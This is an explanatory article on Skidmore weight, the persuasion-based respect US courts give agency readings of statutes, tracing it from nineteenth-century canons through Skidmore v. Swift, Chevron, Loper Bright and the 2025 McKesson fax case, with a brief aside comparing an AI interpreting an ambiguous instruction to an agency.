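# Skidmore weight: how far an interpreter's reasoning should count

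## What it means to give an interpretation weight

Skidmore weight is the influence that a court in the United States gives to a government agency's reading of a statute, in proportion to how persuasive the reading is. The name comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay at a Texas packing plant. The statutes in these cases are laws passed by Congress and administered by agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, administers the Clean Air Act. An agency must interpret a statute to administer it, and often it has published its interpretation well before a judge hears a case on the same question and has to decide how much weight to give it.

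A recent lawsuit about faxes shows the difficulty. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025), the Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars a business from faxing an unsolicited advertisement to a "telephone facsimile machine" unless it tells recipients how to opt out of future faxes. A recipient of a fax without that notice can sue. When Congress passed the Act in 1991, fax machines stood in offices and printed on paper. Many offices now receive their faxes by email or through a web portal. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The ruling concerned a different company, but it mattered a good deal to McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, which was suing the McKesson Corporation over faxed advertisements in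 a federal court in California.

### Ignoring, weighing and obeying

The California judge could have ignored the Commission and reached an answer from the words of the Act, the provisions around them and the two companies' arguments. This would have kept the answer independent of officials who may have an interest in the outcome. But the judge would also have lost the benefit of what those officials know. People who have administered a statute for decades have seen many more disputes under it than any one judge will.

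At the other extreme, the agency's reading binds the judge. The lower courts took this view in the fax case. According to *The Supreme Court Reins in Agency Power Again*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the trial court held that it had to follow the 2019 ruling and gave judgment to McKesson on the claims about online services, and the court of appeals agreed in 2023. Both courts relied on the Hobbs Act, a statute that sends challenges to certain agency orders to the federal courts of appeals. For a judge in this position, once it is clear that the agency has ruled on the point, neither the judge's own opinion of the statute nor the quality of the agency's reasoning makes a difference.

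Skidmore weight lies between these two. The judge must take the agency's explanation seriously but may reject it. As the Court put it in *Skidmore*, an agency's view may have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Its persuasive power depends mainly on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has kept to the same view over time. The Supreme Court also took this middle course in the fax case, reversing the lower courts by six votes to three in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Court held that trial courts in such cases must work out the law's meaning for themselves while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's interpretation.

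Suppose a judge has studied the Act but not yet read the Commission's ruling, and thinks it somewhat more likely than not that an online service counts as a machine. The judge will decide that it counts if he or she ignores the ruling, and that it doesn't if the ruling is binding. If the judge gives the ruling Skidmore weight, the result depends on the Commission's reasoning. The judge may well change his or her mind if the Commission looked closely at how online services work and gave good reasons why the words of the Act do not fit them, but probably won't if the Commission only stated its conclusion in a sentence. A judge who has considered a careful ruling and still disagrees must decide the case on his or her own view.

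Often, though, ignoring, weighing and obeying the agency's reading all lead to the same judgment. This happens when the statute is plain or when the judge would have reached the agency's reading unaided. The choice matters only when the judge is in real doubt or leans the other way. Weight is therefore hard to observe from outside, since a judge who reports having given an agency's view "respect" might have ruled the same way without it.

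Courts also ignore agencies' views more often than the phrase "appropriate respect" suggests. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, an analysis by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation, found that some courts treat an agency's view as one more interpretive aid, which they may use or ignore. Other courts seem to regard the *Skidmore* inquiry as compulsory.

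Lawyers speak of "deference" when a court yields to an agency's interpretation, which is roughly how Ballotpedia's *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* defines the term. But they also routinely speak of "Skidmore deference", although under *Skidmore* a court need not yield at all. Others prefer "Skidmore respect". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes the distinction clearer. The Court wrote that in the older cases the views of the executive branch could "inform" a court's judgment but did not "supersede" it, and it contrasted that kind of respect with "binding deference". "Weight" is the safer word for what *Skidmore* describes, because the amount of weight can vary and can be zero.

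### Chevron deference and section 706

From 1984 to 2024, a different rule, much closer to obedience, overshadowed *Skidmore*. Lawyers call it Chevron deference, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). The Clean Air Act required a permit for any new or modified major "stationary source" of pollution in areas that had missed national air-quality standards, but it was disputed whether the source was each polluting device in a factory or the whole factory. In 1981 the EPA issued a regulation that let states treat the whole plant as one source, as if it stood under a single bubble, so that a company could replace one piece of equipment without meeting the permit conditions as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Court set out two steps for deciding whether the regulation was lawful. At step one, the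 judge uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to determine whether Congress has "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it has, its answer governs, whatever the agency thinks. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the judge asks at step two only whether the agency's answer is a "permissible" reading of it, and must accept a permissible reading even if the judge would have chosen another. The Court found that Congress had no specific intention about treating a whole plant as one source, judged the EPA's reading reasonable and upheld the regulation.

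Only a year before that regulation, in 1980, the EPA had adopted one that ruled out the bubble in these same areas. The agency changed its mind after a new administration took office. Under *Skidmore*, such a reversal counts against an agency, since consistency is part of what gives a reading its weight. The *Chevron* Court did not hold it against the EPA, because it thought an agency ought to keep reconsidering its policies. The judge had to accept the agency's current reading, so long as it was reasonable.

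Chevron deference still did not require complete obedience. A judge could decline to defer at step one by finding the statute clear, or at step two by finding the agency's reading unreasonable. Within those limits, the agency chose the meaning. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reports that more than 18,000 court decisions cite *Chevron*, an average of over 450 a year, and that 70 Supreme Court decisions depended on it. The Court abandoned the rule in *Loper Bright*, largely because of the Administrative Procedure Act, a statute almost forty years older than *Chevron*.

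That statute is the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed in 1946. *On the Interpretive Foundations of the APA* (Bamzai, 2024) describes several years of debate before its passage. Under section 706 (*Scope of review*, 2011), a court that reviews an agency's action "shall decide all relevant questions of law, interpret constitutional and statutory provisions", and determine what the terms of the action mean. The court must also set aside any action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", and any factual finding from certain formal hearings that lacks "substantial evidence".

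The words "deference" and "weight" do not appear in the section. In *Skidmore*, decided two years before the Act, the Court noted that Congress had not specified how much deference courts owed the official whose views were in question. Forty years after *Skidmore*, the Court decided *Chevron* without mentioning the Act, as it later pointed out in *Loper Bright*.

### How agencies make their readings known

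Agencies announce their readings in several forms, which can take anywhere from an afternoon to years to produce, and courts have long cared about the difference.

The most formal kind of agency interpretation is the regulation, or rule. The agency typically publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them and then issues a final text. A valid rule binds the public much as a statute does. The rule challenged in *Loper Bright* is an example. Under a federal fisheries statute, the government may require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress named three groups of vessels whose owners must pay for the observers, and the Atlantic herring fleet was not one of them. In 2013 a regional council proposed that herring boats pay when federal money ran out, and in 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a rule to that effect. The Service estimated the cost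 at up to $710 a day, enough to reduce a vessel owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

Several family fishing businesses sued, and the judges of the appeals court in Washington split at Chevron's step one. The majority thought the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" about who pays for observers, so it moved to step two and accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The dissenting judge thought Congress had settled the question by providing for industry-paid observers in other fisheries and saying nothing about this one, which left the agency without the power to require them here. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a judge was willing to call a statute unclear.

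The word "binding" can mislead here. A rule made after public comment binds the herring fleet, in that an owner who disregards it risks a penalty. *Chevron* and *Skidmore* address the separate question of whether the agency's reading of the statute also binds a judge who must decide if the rule is lawful. The two senses of "binding" are closest where Congress has expressly told an agency to fill in part of a statute by regulation. The *Chevron* Court gave such regulations "controlling weight" unless they were arbitrary or plainly contrary to the statute.

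Agencies also interpret statutes when they decide individual cases. The Federal Communications Commission did so in its 2019 declaratory ruling on online faxes, in a matter that concerned a firm called Amerifactors. Some agencies hold hearings much like a court's. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, decided in the 1940s that the newsboys who sold a publisher's papers were its "employees" under federal labour law. Such a decision settles the matter for the parties, but others with the same problem will read it too, as McKesson's lawyers evidently did.

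Agencies also interpret the law less formally, in letters answering questions from employers or taxpayers, manuals for their own staff, bulletins, policy statements, and the briefs that government lawyers file in court. Lawyers call much of this guidance. An agency can generally issue guidance without public comment or a hearing, and guidance does not itself bind the public. People follow it anyway because it is a fair indication of when the agency will take action against them.

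*Skidmore* itself concerned material of this kind. Seven employees of a packing plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent in or near the company's fire hall, waiting for alarms that rarely came. Congress had left it to the courts to decide what counts as working time, but it had also created an Administrator who could ask a court to stop violations. The Administrator had published a bulletin on how he would treat hours of waiting, with examples such as the operator of a small telephone exchange in her own home who usually gets several hours of unbroken sleep. None of the examples matched the men in the fire hall, so the Administrator addressed their case in a brief he filed as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers advice. He said that the time for sleeping and eating should be left out and the rest counted.

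The Court said that nothing in the bulletin or the brief could settle the case. The Administrator had not heard evidence from opposing sides or made findings on it, as a court or hearing board would. But the Court did not treat his views as just another litigant's opinion, calling them "a body of experience and informed judgment" from which courts could properly seek guidance.

An AI system that receives an unclear instruction is in a position somewhat like the agency's. If a user asks it to "clear out the old project files", it has to settle on a reading, such as deleting the files or archiving them, before it acts. Someone must then decide how far to trust that reading and the reasons the system gives for it. None of the courts or commentators above makes this comparison, and how well it holds is an open question.

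## Respect for executive readings of statutes before 1940

American courts were giving weight to officials' readings of statutes more than a century before *Skidmore*, on two main grounds. The first was that a contemporaneous construction, a reading adopted soon after the legislature passed the statute, is evidence of what the words meant then, because the people who adopted it, unlike later judges, were there. The second was that people rely on a long-standing construction, so a court that rejects it after thirty years disrupts the arrangements they have based on it. This second ground can hold even if the reading was doubtful to begin with. An early reading that nobody overturns becomes a long-standing one, so many cases involve both grounds, and the judges did not always separate them.

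### Salt licks, a surgeon and a boatswain

Later courts traced the rule to a dispute over twenty or thirty acres of Nashville, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Edwards' Lessee v. Darby* (1827). In 1782 North Carolina, which then controlled the territory, promised land there to its soldiers. The same statute reserved each salt lick and salt spring, with 640 acres around it, as public property, and appointed commissioners to lay off the soldiers' shares. The commissioners decided that the French Lick was one of the reserved sites. In 1784 they had a line surveyed around it that enclosed more than 640 acres, including the disputed town lots. In 1818 Patrick Darby claimed these lots as vacant land. Tennessee granted them to him, he conveyed them to Edwards, and the lawsuit that followed sought to remove the people who held them.

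The case against the occupants was that the statute had never authorised the commissioners to survey the reserved sites, so their line had no legal effect. The Court admitted that the statute did not give this power expressly. But the commissioners had to keep the soldiers' land clear of the reserves, and they could hardly do so without deciding where the reserves were. Only after this argument from the statute did the Court add that the contemporaneous construction of those appointed to carry out a doubtful law deserves "very great respect". It then pointed to a statute of 1789 in which the legislature had, in effect, ratified the surveys. The commissioners' reading, adopted within two years of the original statute, was therefore one of three supports for the conclusion that Darby's grant was void. (The Court reversed the judgment all the same, because the trial judge had let the jury consider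 an unrelated question about jurisdiction.)

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Moore* (1878), the Navy Department's reading of a pay provision probably made no difference to the result. Andrew Moore joined the Navy as an assistant surgeon in 1869 and passed the examination for promotion in February 1874, which made him a "passed assistant-surgeon". Officers of that grade got a pay rise five years after their "appointment". Moore counted the five years from 1869, while the Navy counted them from 1874, as it always had under the provision, a difference of $409.95. The Court agreed with the Navy, mostly because the text set separate pay scales for assistant surgeons and passed assistant surgeons. On Moore's reading, a man who passed the examination after ten years' service would have earned five years' pay as a passed assistant before he became one.

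After saying that the Navy was right, the Court added that courts should not overrule such a reading "without cogent reasons", because the officers concerned are usually able men and "masters of the subject", and have often drafted the laws they later interpret. The point about drafting is a version of the first ground, since a drafter's reading is about as contemporaneous as one could find. The point about mastery does not depend on time and would apply just as well to a reading that an expert official adopted last week.

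Seven years later an official reading did decide a case, at least by the Court's account. James Brown, a Navy boatswain, was placed on the retired list in 1872 because he was no longer fit for duty. From July 1875 he received $500 a year. After he died, the administratrix of his estate sued for a boatswain's full pay from that date. She argued that the retirement statute of 1861 covered only commissioned officers, and Brown was a warrant officer. The text gave some support to her argument, since it referred to an officer's duties under "his commission". In *Brown v. United States* (1885), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the point would be open to doubt if it were new. But the President and the Navy Department had applied the statute to warrant officers since soon after its passage, had never departed from that view and had retired large numbers of men under it. The Court held that a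 reading with that history "in a case of doubt ought to turn the scale", and it ruled against the estate.

*Brown* rests on both grounds. The reading was early, and by 1885 it had stood for more than twenty years. If the administratrix was right, the Navy had unlawfully retired every warrant officer on the list. *United States v. Pugh*, an older case that the Court quoted in *Brown*, rests more or less on the second ground alone. It concerned a statute on abandoned and captured property, and the justices called the question "by no means free from doubt". They declined to interfere "at this late day" with a rule that the executive and the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government, had followed for so long. That argument depends on the practice being settled, not on its having begun early.

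*Denig v. United States*, a 1902 Court of Claims decision, comes close to isolating the first ground. A lieutenant-commander wanted the pay of a fleet engineer. Judge Peelle thought the question was at most doubtful and declined to go behind an official's action under an 1899 statute, quoting the "cogent reasons" formula from *Moore*. The statute was only three years old, so nobody can have relied on the official's reading for long. The reading may have prevailed because it was early, but the claim in *Moore* that officials are masters of their subject would explain the result equally well.

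### When the officials' reading had no effect

Either kind of respect depended on the statute being unclear. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this limit to established practice in *United States v. Alger* (1894), a case about longevity pay, which officers earned for length of service. The Navy Department habitually made an officer resign before it gave him a new appointment, which raised the question whether his service had been continuous. The Court said the department's practical construction would carry "great weight" if the statute were doubtful, but it found the statute perfectly clear and gave the practice no weight.

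Early readings faced the same limit. A note printed beneath the passage on "very great respect" in the *Edwards' Lessee* report cites *Swift Co. v. United States* for the point that the rule applies only where there is "ambiguity and doubt". The limit suits the first ground, that an early reading is evidence of meaning, because a judge who finds the meaning plain needs no more evidence. It fits the second ground, reliance, less well. People can rely for decades on a plainly wrong reading and lose just as much when a court corrects it, but the rule in *Alger* gives them no protection. The judges evidently let reliance settle doubts about a statute's meaning but not override a plain meaning.

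An earlier case from the federal circuit court in Maryland, *Goldsborough v. United States* (1840), supports the same conclusion. The court held that an acting purser, the officer who handled a ship's money, had no right to a commission of two and a half per cent on the sums he paid out. It ruled that where Congress has fixed an official's compensation, neither the President nor a department can raise or lower it by order unless Congress has given them that power.

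### Mandamus and Susan Decatur's pension

In the same year, the Supreme Court let stand a Navy Secretary's reading of a pension law. Its language sounds far more deferential because the lawsuit was of a different kind.

On 3 March 1837 Congress gave the widows of naval officers who had died in service a pension of half their husbands' monthly pay. The same day it passed a resolution granting a pension and arrears to Susan Decatur, the widow of Commodore Stephen Decatur. Both pensions were to come from the navy pension fund, which Congress had maintained since 1799 with part of the proceeds from captured ships (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). Decatur wanted both, but the Attorney General advised that she could choose only one. She took the general pension under protest. When a new Secretary of the Navy, James Paulding, refused to reopen the matter, she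 asked a court in Washington for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding an official to do his duty. In her petition she put the sum owed under the resolution at $18,597.

She lost in that court and again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Decatur v. Paulding* (1840). A court could issue mandamus to make an official perform a "ministerial" duty, one that leaves him nothing to decide. According to the summary at the head of the reported case, the Secretary's duty was not ministerial, because the head of a department must use his judgment in "expounding the laws" under which he acts. Judges who interfered with that work by mandamus would produce "nothing but mischief". But according to the same summary, if a suit required the Court to interpret such a law, it would not be bound by a department head's reading and would say so if it thought him wrong.

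The Secretary's decision therefore stood without the Court having found his reading correct, or even reasonable. One justice, Baldwin, did interpret the two laws in *Decatur v. Paulding*. He agreed that the writ should not issue, but he rejected Decatur's claim on the merits because he concluded that Congress had not intended to give her both pensions. His colleagues decided only that they could not answer that question by mandamus.

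The limit lasted well beyond the 1840s. According to Justia's summary of *Dunlap v. Black* (1888), another pension case, courts would not use mandamus to interfere with an official's ordinary duties, "even where those duties require an interpretation of the law", because no statute let them hear appeals from his decisions. They would step in if he refused to act at all, or if the duty was merely ministerial.

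These mandamus cases are little evidence of how much weight judges had to give an official's reading when they had full power to decide, because they reflect a limit on one remedy. Some defenders of Chevron deference still give real weight to them, since the results look like judicial acceptance of the executive's interpretation. *A Hail Mary for the Administrative State*, which argues for Chevron on originalist grounds, meaning from how people understood the law when it was adopted, appeals to the principles underlying mandamus as support for judicial restraint. That argument has some force, because the official's reading was final for a claimant with no other way into court, whatever judges might have thought of it. But judges had full power to decide more often as time went on. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, describes how the Judiciary Act of 1875, which let federal courts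 hear cases arising under federal law generally, moved review of agencies away from its basis in mandamus.

### Canons of interpretation or deference to officials

*Chevron* led to debate over whether the older practice was a form of deference. The Court cited *Brown*, *Moore* and *Edwards' Lessee* in a footnote to that decision. According to Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, Justice Antonin Scalia later defended the *Chevron* rule by writing that it conformed to a long history in which courts let the executive reasonably resolve statutory ambiguities.

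Aditya Bamzai disputed that history in *The Origins of Judicial Deference to Executive Interpretation* (2017), which, in Stiglitz's judgment, seems to have influenced the Supreme Court's account in *Loper Bright*. Bamzai argues that nineteenth-century judges with power to decide a legal question by default decided it for themselves. They then applied two canons, or general rules of interpretation, one favouring contemporaneous readings and the other customary ones. These canons often favoured officials' readings, presumably because officials are usually the first to apply a statute and go on applying it longest. But in a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Arguments against judicial deference*, Bamzai says that the respect was due "because of the interpretation's nature". On this account, the same reading would have earned the same respect if someone else had adopted it, and general deference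 to agencies as agencies came only in the 1940s.

McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, draw on Bamzai to show that the canons covered early readings by "a wide variety of actors". English judges had thought that people who were alive when a law passed were the most likely to understand it. McGinnis and Pillari add a reason for treating earliness differently from expertise. An expert can explain their knowledge to a judge, who can assess the explanation, but someone who was in government when Congress passed the statute may have picked up an understanding of it that no modern judge can reproduce.

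If Bamzai is right, courts applying the canons should give no respect to a recent reading that contradicts an older one. That is hard to reconcile with *Chevron*, where the EPA had changed its position on the bubble. The officials in the footnote's three old cases had all kept to their view.

The main reply is *Chevron Debates and the Constitutional Transformation of Administrative Law* (2020) by Craig Green, a law professor at Temple University. Green assembled a database of Supreme Court decisions and found various forms of administrative deference as far back as 1827, with many more from the 1940s on. He grants that the cases before *Chevron* were sometimes inconsistent and that details changed, but he disputes the claim that deference violates the Constitution. By his account, no judge had made that claim about *Chevron* before Justice Clarence Thomas in 2015. Green argues that if courts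 accepted deference as ordinary for almost two centuries, those who now call it unconstitutional have a heavier burden of proof.

Green's history makes it hard to argue that the Constitution forbids a judge to give an official's reading any weight. It gives much less support to Chevron deference. Leaving aside the mandamus cases, none of the decisions described above required a judge to accept a reading that he thought inferior to another. *Pugh* comes closest, but the justices there were unsure of the answer and did not say that they had a better one. In this respect the cases support Bamzai. Ballotpedia also quotes the legal historian Ann Woolhandler, who found that the predominant form of review in the early Republic left the final say to the judges.

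I would not say the same for Bamzai's claim that it made no difference whose reading it was.

In *Edwards' Lessee*, the Court spoke of respect for those appointed to carry out the law, and in *Moore* it praised the officers' ability and command of their subject. These reasons concern who interpreted the statute as well as how old the interpretation was. Interpreters outside the executive also counted, such as the legislature in *Edwards' Lessee* and the Court of Claims in *Pugh*, but those were public bodies. None of these cases shows a court respecting a private person's early interpretation.

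Michigan's courts had adopted the formula from *Moore* by 1935. According to a 1999 opinion of the state's supreme court, quoted in a digest of cases citing *Moore*, a number of Michigan decisions applied the formula without regard to how long the official reading had stood.

The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in *Bates & Guild Co. v. Payne* (1904). According to Stiglitz, the majority wrote that where Congress has left questions of fact to a department, the department's decisions even on questions "of law alone" carry a strong presumption of correctness, and courts will not ordinarily review them. The majority mentioned neither canon. Justice Harlan objected in dissent that the Court had overthrown a rule of construction more than three-quarters of a century old, which would date the rule to about the time of *Edwards' Lessee*. Bamzai treats the decision as an anomaly, while Ronald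 Levin doubts that it was so unusual. Stiglitz mostly sides with Bamzai, because the Court referred to the case only ten times between 1904 and 1937, and often on findings of fact.

The Court could still give an official reading weight without asking whether it was early or customary. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1919), another of Stiglitz's examples, it called the agency's position "entitled to weight as an administrative interpretation of the act" and said the position matched its own impression of the words' natural meaning.

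## Skidmore v. Swift (1944) and the factors that give a reading weight

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court drew very little on more than a century of practice in deciding how far an official's reading of a statute should count. The statute was the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, and the official was the Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division in the Department of Labor. McGinnis and Pillari date his bulletin on waiting time to July 1939, so Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, could have called it a contemporaneous construction. Jackson did not mention the bulletin's age, and most of his reasons would apply just as well to a new one.

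### Nights in the fire hall

The seven men worked at Swift's packing plant in Fort Worth from 7:00 in the morning to 3:30 in the afternoon, five days a week, with half an hour for lunch. Two of them looked after the fire hall and its equipment, and the others ran elevators or worked as relief firemen. They had also agreed orally to spend three and a half to four nights a week in the fire hall or within hailing distance of it. Swift provided beds, steam heat, air conditioning, a pool table, a domino table and a radio. It paid the men fifty cents, later sixty-four, for each alarm they answered, but nothing separate for the rest of the night.

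According to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case in 1943, Skidmore answered an alarm about once every two and a half months, and a colleague named Millican never answered one. The men wanted overtime for all their time in the fire hall. They claimed about $77,000, or $11,000 a man, including lawyers' fees and the extra damages that the Act provided. Their salaries were $27 to $29 a week, according to the trial court. Swift argued that none of the time counted.

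The Administrator had no power to settle the dispute. Congress had told him to define which executives were exempt from the Act, but on what counted as working time he could only investigate, publish his views and sue. He still needed a view about waiting time, because he had to decide which employers to take to court.

He set out that view in Interpretative Bulletin No. 13. He thought that waiting time needed a more flexible approach than counting all of it or none. How much counted depended on how free the employee was to do as he liked while on call and how many hours he usually went without active work. The bulletin's examples included a man who tended the pump of a small oil well and the watchman of a lumber camp in the off season. Such people might be on duty twenty-four hours a day but ordinarily got a night's sleep, time for meals and some time to themselves.

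The same tests explain the compromise in his brief to the Supreme Court. He excluded sleep and meals from working time because alarms rarely interrupted them and the men would have slept and eaten anyway. He counted the rest because, even if the men enjoyed their pool and dominoes, nothing showed that they would have spent the evening that way if they had been free to leave.

These positions differed widely in the hours they counted. From 3:30 p.m. to 7:00 a.m. is 15.5 hours. If a man spent all of that time in the fire hall on 3.5 nights a week, the employees' rule would add 54.25 hours to his working week, the Administrator's rule would add 22.75 (assuming nine hours a night for sleep and meals), and Swift's rule would add none. The men claimed less than the full 15.5 hours. Judge Lemley (1946), who obtained the *Skidmore* record in *Bridgeman v. Ford, Bacon & Davis, Inc.*, a later case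 about firemen at an Arkansas ammunition plant, reported that the suit was for 12.5 hours a night.

| Rule | Hours added per week, at 15.5 hours a night | Hours added per week, at the 12.5 hours claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Swift: no fire-hall time counts | 0 | 0 |
| Administrator: all of it counts except nine hours for sleep and meals | 22.75 | 12.25 |
| Employees: all of it counts | 54.25 | 43.75 |

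The day shifts alone came to forty hours, so once the Act's weekly limit had fallen to forty, every added hour was overtime.

### What the Court decided

The Court reversed the judgment for Swift because the trial judge had made a legal mistake, and it left the hours for the trial court to work out. It praised the Administrator's experience and reversed as he had urged, but it did not adopt his compromise.

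The trial judge, James Clifton Wilson, had ruled in 1942 that playing pool or sleeping "does not constitute work", even if the man doing it might have to answer an alarm. He thought the Administrator agreed, and quoted at length a paragraph of the bulletin about the pumper and the watchman, which said that the facts might show such an employee "is not working at all times" while on call. Wilson seems to have taken this as support for counting none of the on-call time. But the paragraph ended by saying that the Division would accept "a reasonable computation of working hours", which makes sense only if some of the time might count.

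Wilson (1942) wrote in *Buckner v. Armour & Co.*, a similar case against another Fort Worth packing company, that the Administrator's interpretation had influenced his ruling in *Skidmore*. He had given weight to the agency's reading but had misunderstood it, and the Administrator later asked the Supreme Court to reverse a decision that rested partly on his own bulletin.

The Fifth Circuit affirmed Wilson's judgment, but the Seventh Circuit ruled for the employees in a case about fire guards at an Armour plant. As Lemley recounts, those men finished their active work at 5 p.m. and stayed on call until 8 the next morning. The trial judge deducted seven hours for sleep and an hour and a half for meals, and counted the remaining six and a half hours as work.

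The Supreme Court took both cases to resolve the conflict and decided them on the same day. In *Armour & Co. v. Wantock* (1944), it upheld the award because both lower courts had found on the facts that this waiting was work. In *Skidmore*, it held that no principle of law prevents waiting time from being working time. Whether particular waiting counts is a question of fact, which depends on what the parties agreed, how they behaved under the agreement and what the service involved. In Jackson's terms, an employee may have been "engaged to wait" or may have "waited to be engaged". Wilson had apparently never made that inquiry properly because he believed that waiting could not be work, so the Court sent the case back.

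The Court concluded that waiting can be work without relying on the Administrator. It discussed his views in connection with the remaining question of which of these men's hours counted as work, which it did not answer. It pointed out that the evidence differed in some respects from that in *Armour*, where the men got no separate pay for alarms. As a later court observed in *Gaetke v. United States*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the firemen should be paid for sleeping and eating. The famous passage on weight is therefore guidance to a trial judge on how to use the Administrator's views, which the Court did not itself use to choose between two readings of the Act.

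The Administrator's approach prevailed in the end. Lemley obtained the trial court's new findings and judgment from its clerk. The court found that the men had between eight and nine hours each night for uninterrupted sleep, dressing and other private pursuits. It held that the rest of their time in the fire hall, roughly four of the 12.5 hours, was working time.

### Why the Administrator's views deserved respect

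Before he came to the factors, Jackson gave several grounds for respecting the Administrator's views. One was that the Administrator formed them in the course of his official duty. He had to use his reading of the statute to decide which employers to sue, and people tend to take more care over a view they must act on. Official duty can also distort judgment, because someone whose job is to stop violations may be too ready to find them. There was little sign of that in *Skidmore*, where the Administrator's position gave neither side what it wanted.

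Jackson also relied on the Administrator's "more specialized experience and broader investigations". The Administrator had dealt with waiting time in many trades and knew how employers and employees customarily handled it, while a judge hearing the case saw only one fire hall. This knowledge helps in deciding whether a night on call is more like work or rest. It would help much less in a dispute about the statute's grammar, where the judge is at no disadvantage.

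The last ground is consistency, which matters whether or not the Administrator was likely to be right. Employees could sue for overtime under the Act, and the Administrator could sue to stop violations. Jackson wrote that the standards in these two kinds of case should differ "only where justified by very good reasons". If the Administrator left sleeping time out of working hours but the courts counted it, an employer who followed the bulletin would have no trouble from the Administrator but would owe his employees back pay for every night they slept at the plant. If the courts were more lenient, the Administrator would waste effort on employers who had done nothing unlawful.

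This ground supports following the agency's reading whether it is mediocre or excellent, and it seems to make departing from that reading harder than a test of persuasion alone would. If only persuasion matters, a judge who finds the employees' reading slightly better has reason to adopt it. But a slight advantage is hardly a "very good reason" for applying different standards in private and public suits. Jackson also noted that the Court had given Treasury rulings "considerable and in some cases decisive weight", which again seems to mean more than a willingness to be convinced. He did not explain how to reconcile these remarks with his statement that the Administrator's rulings were "not controlling".

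### The four factors

Jackson made the weight of the Administrator's judgment depend on how thoroughly the Administrator had evidently considered the question, whether the reasoning was valid, whether the judgment agreed with "earlier and later pronouncements", and anything else that made it persuasive. He did not rank these factors or say what a judge should do when they conflict, as when an agency abandons an old view after careful study.

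Thoroughness is evidence that the agency has not overlooked anything important. An official who has tested a rule against the telephone operator, the pumper and the watchman is more likely to have noticed its faults than one who has considered a single job. But a judge can see only the thoroughness that is "evident" in what the agency wrote, and length can mislead, because a long document may repeat a few points and a short letter may have taken months of work. An agency can also be thorough about the wrong cases. The paragraph that Wilson quoted concerned people who lived on their employer's premises. The firemen lived elsewhere, so unlike the pumper, they were away from home when they spent a night at work.

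Valid reasoning bears directly on whether a reading is right, whereas thoroughness and consistency only make an agency more likely to be right. The Administrator's argument is an example of what a judge has to check. He treated a man asleep in the fire hall differently from a man listening to the radio there, although both were on call. The Seventh Circuit had remarked in *Armour* that such a distinction suggested inconsistency. The Administrator answered by comparing how each man spent the night with what he would have done off duty. A man would have slept either way, but he probably wouldn't have chosen to spend the evening at a packing plant. This answer is fair if sleeping away from home is no great hardship, which the Administrator more or less assumed.

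A judge can assess that kind of reasoning without special knowledge. The facts behind it are harder to assess, and a valid argument from false premises can mislead a judge because each step follows. The argument for not counting sleep as working time fails if alarms wake the men every night. In *Bridgeman*, Lemley had figures showing that emergency calls had taken up an average of 41 minutes in every hundred hours of the firemen's rest time. He described the Administrator's interpretations as "fair, just and reasonable" and ruled that the men's eight-hour rest period was not working time.

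Consistency gives some assurance that a reading does not depend on who holds office or who would win the current case. The Administrator did well on this factor. The tests in his brief came from a bulletin he had published before the case reached the Supreme Court, and they fitted a letter of October 1943, reproduced in *Bridgeman*, in which his deputy told the War Department that it could leave firemen's eight-hour rest periods unpaid. Still, an agency can be consistently wrong, and if officials repeat an old answer without reconsidering it, the repetition adds almost nothing. An agency that drops a reading because experience has shown its faults will also lose credit for inconsistency, even though its judgment has improved.

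Jackson's reference to "later pronouncements" means that a bulletin's weight can change after publication, and a judge may rightly give it less if the agency has since contradicted it. The older canon of long-standing construction also favoured consistent readings, but partly to protect people who had relied on them, whereas Jackson listed consistency only as something that makes a reading persuasive.

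The final factor, everything else that gives a reading power to persuade, is close to circular, since it amounts to giving a reading weight for whatever makes it weighty. It is still useful, because no short list could cover every kind of agency and statute. Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, report that the Supreme Court has since recognised other factors, including the formality of the agency's procedure, its expertise and the fit between its reading and the statute's purpose. The danger is that judges can nearly always find some feature to call persuasive if they like the agency's conclusion, or one that is missing if they don't.

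The factors also overlap. Careful study tends to produce better arguments, and good arguments give an agency less reason to change its position. A judge who credits an agency separately for its study, its arguments and its consistency may be counting much of the same merit three times.

### Employers' reliance on the Administrator

McGinnis and Pillari argue that *Skidmore* was originally about fairness to employers who needed to rely on the Administrator's guidance, not a general rule about agencies. Ordinary businesspeople had to work out for themselves how to comply with the Fair Labor Standards Act, and mistakes could be ruinous. An employer could owe double damages to a whole group of employees, and a criminal violation could bring a fine of $10,000 or six months in prison. McGinnis and Pillari read Jackson's statement that "litigants may properly resort" to the Administrator's views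 for guidance to mean that employers were entitled to rely on those views. They say this also explains the interest in thoroughness and consistency, because no sensible employer would plan around guidance that was careless or kept changing.

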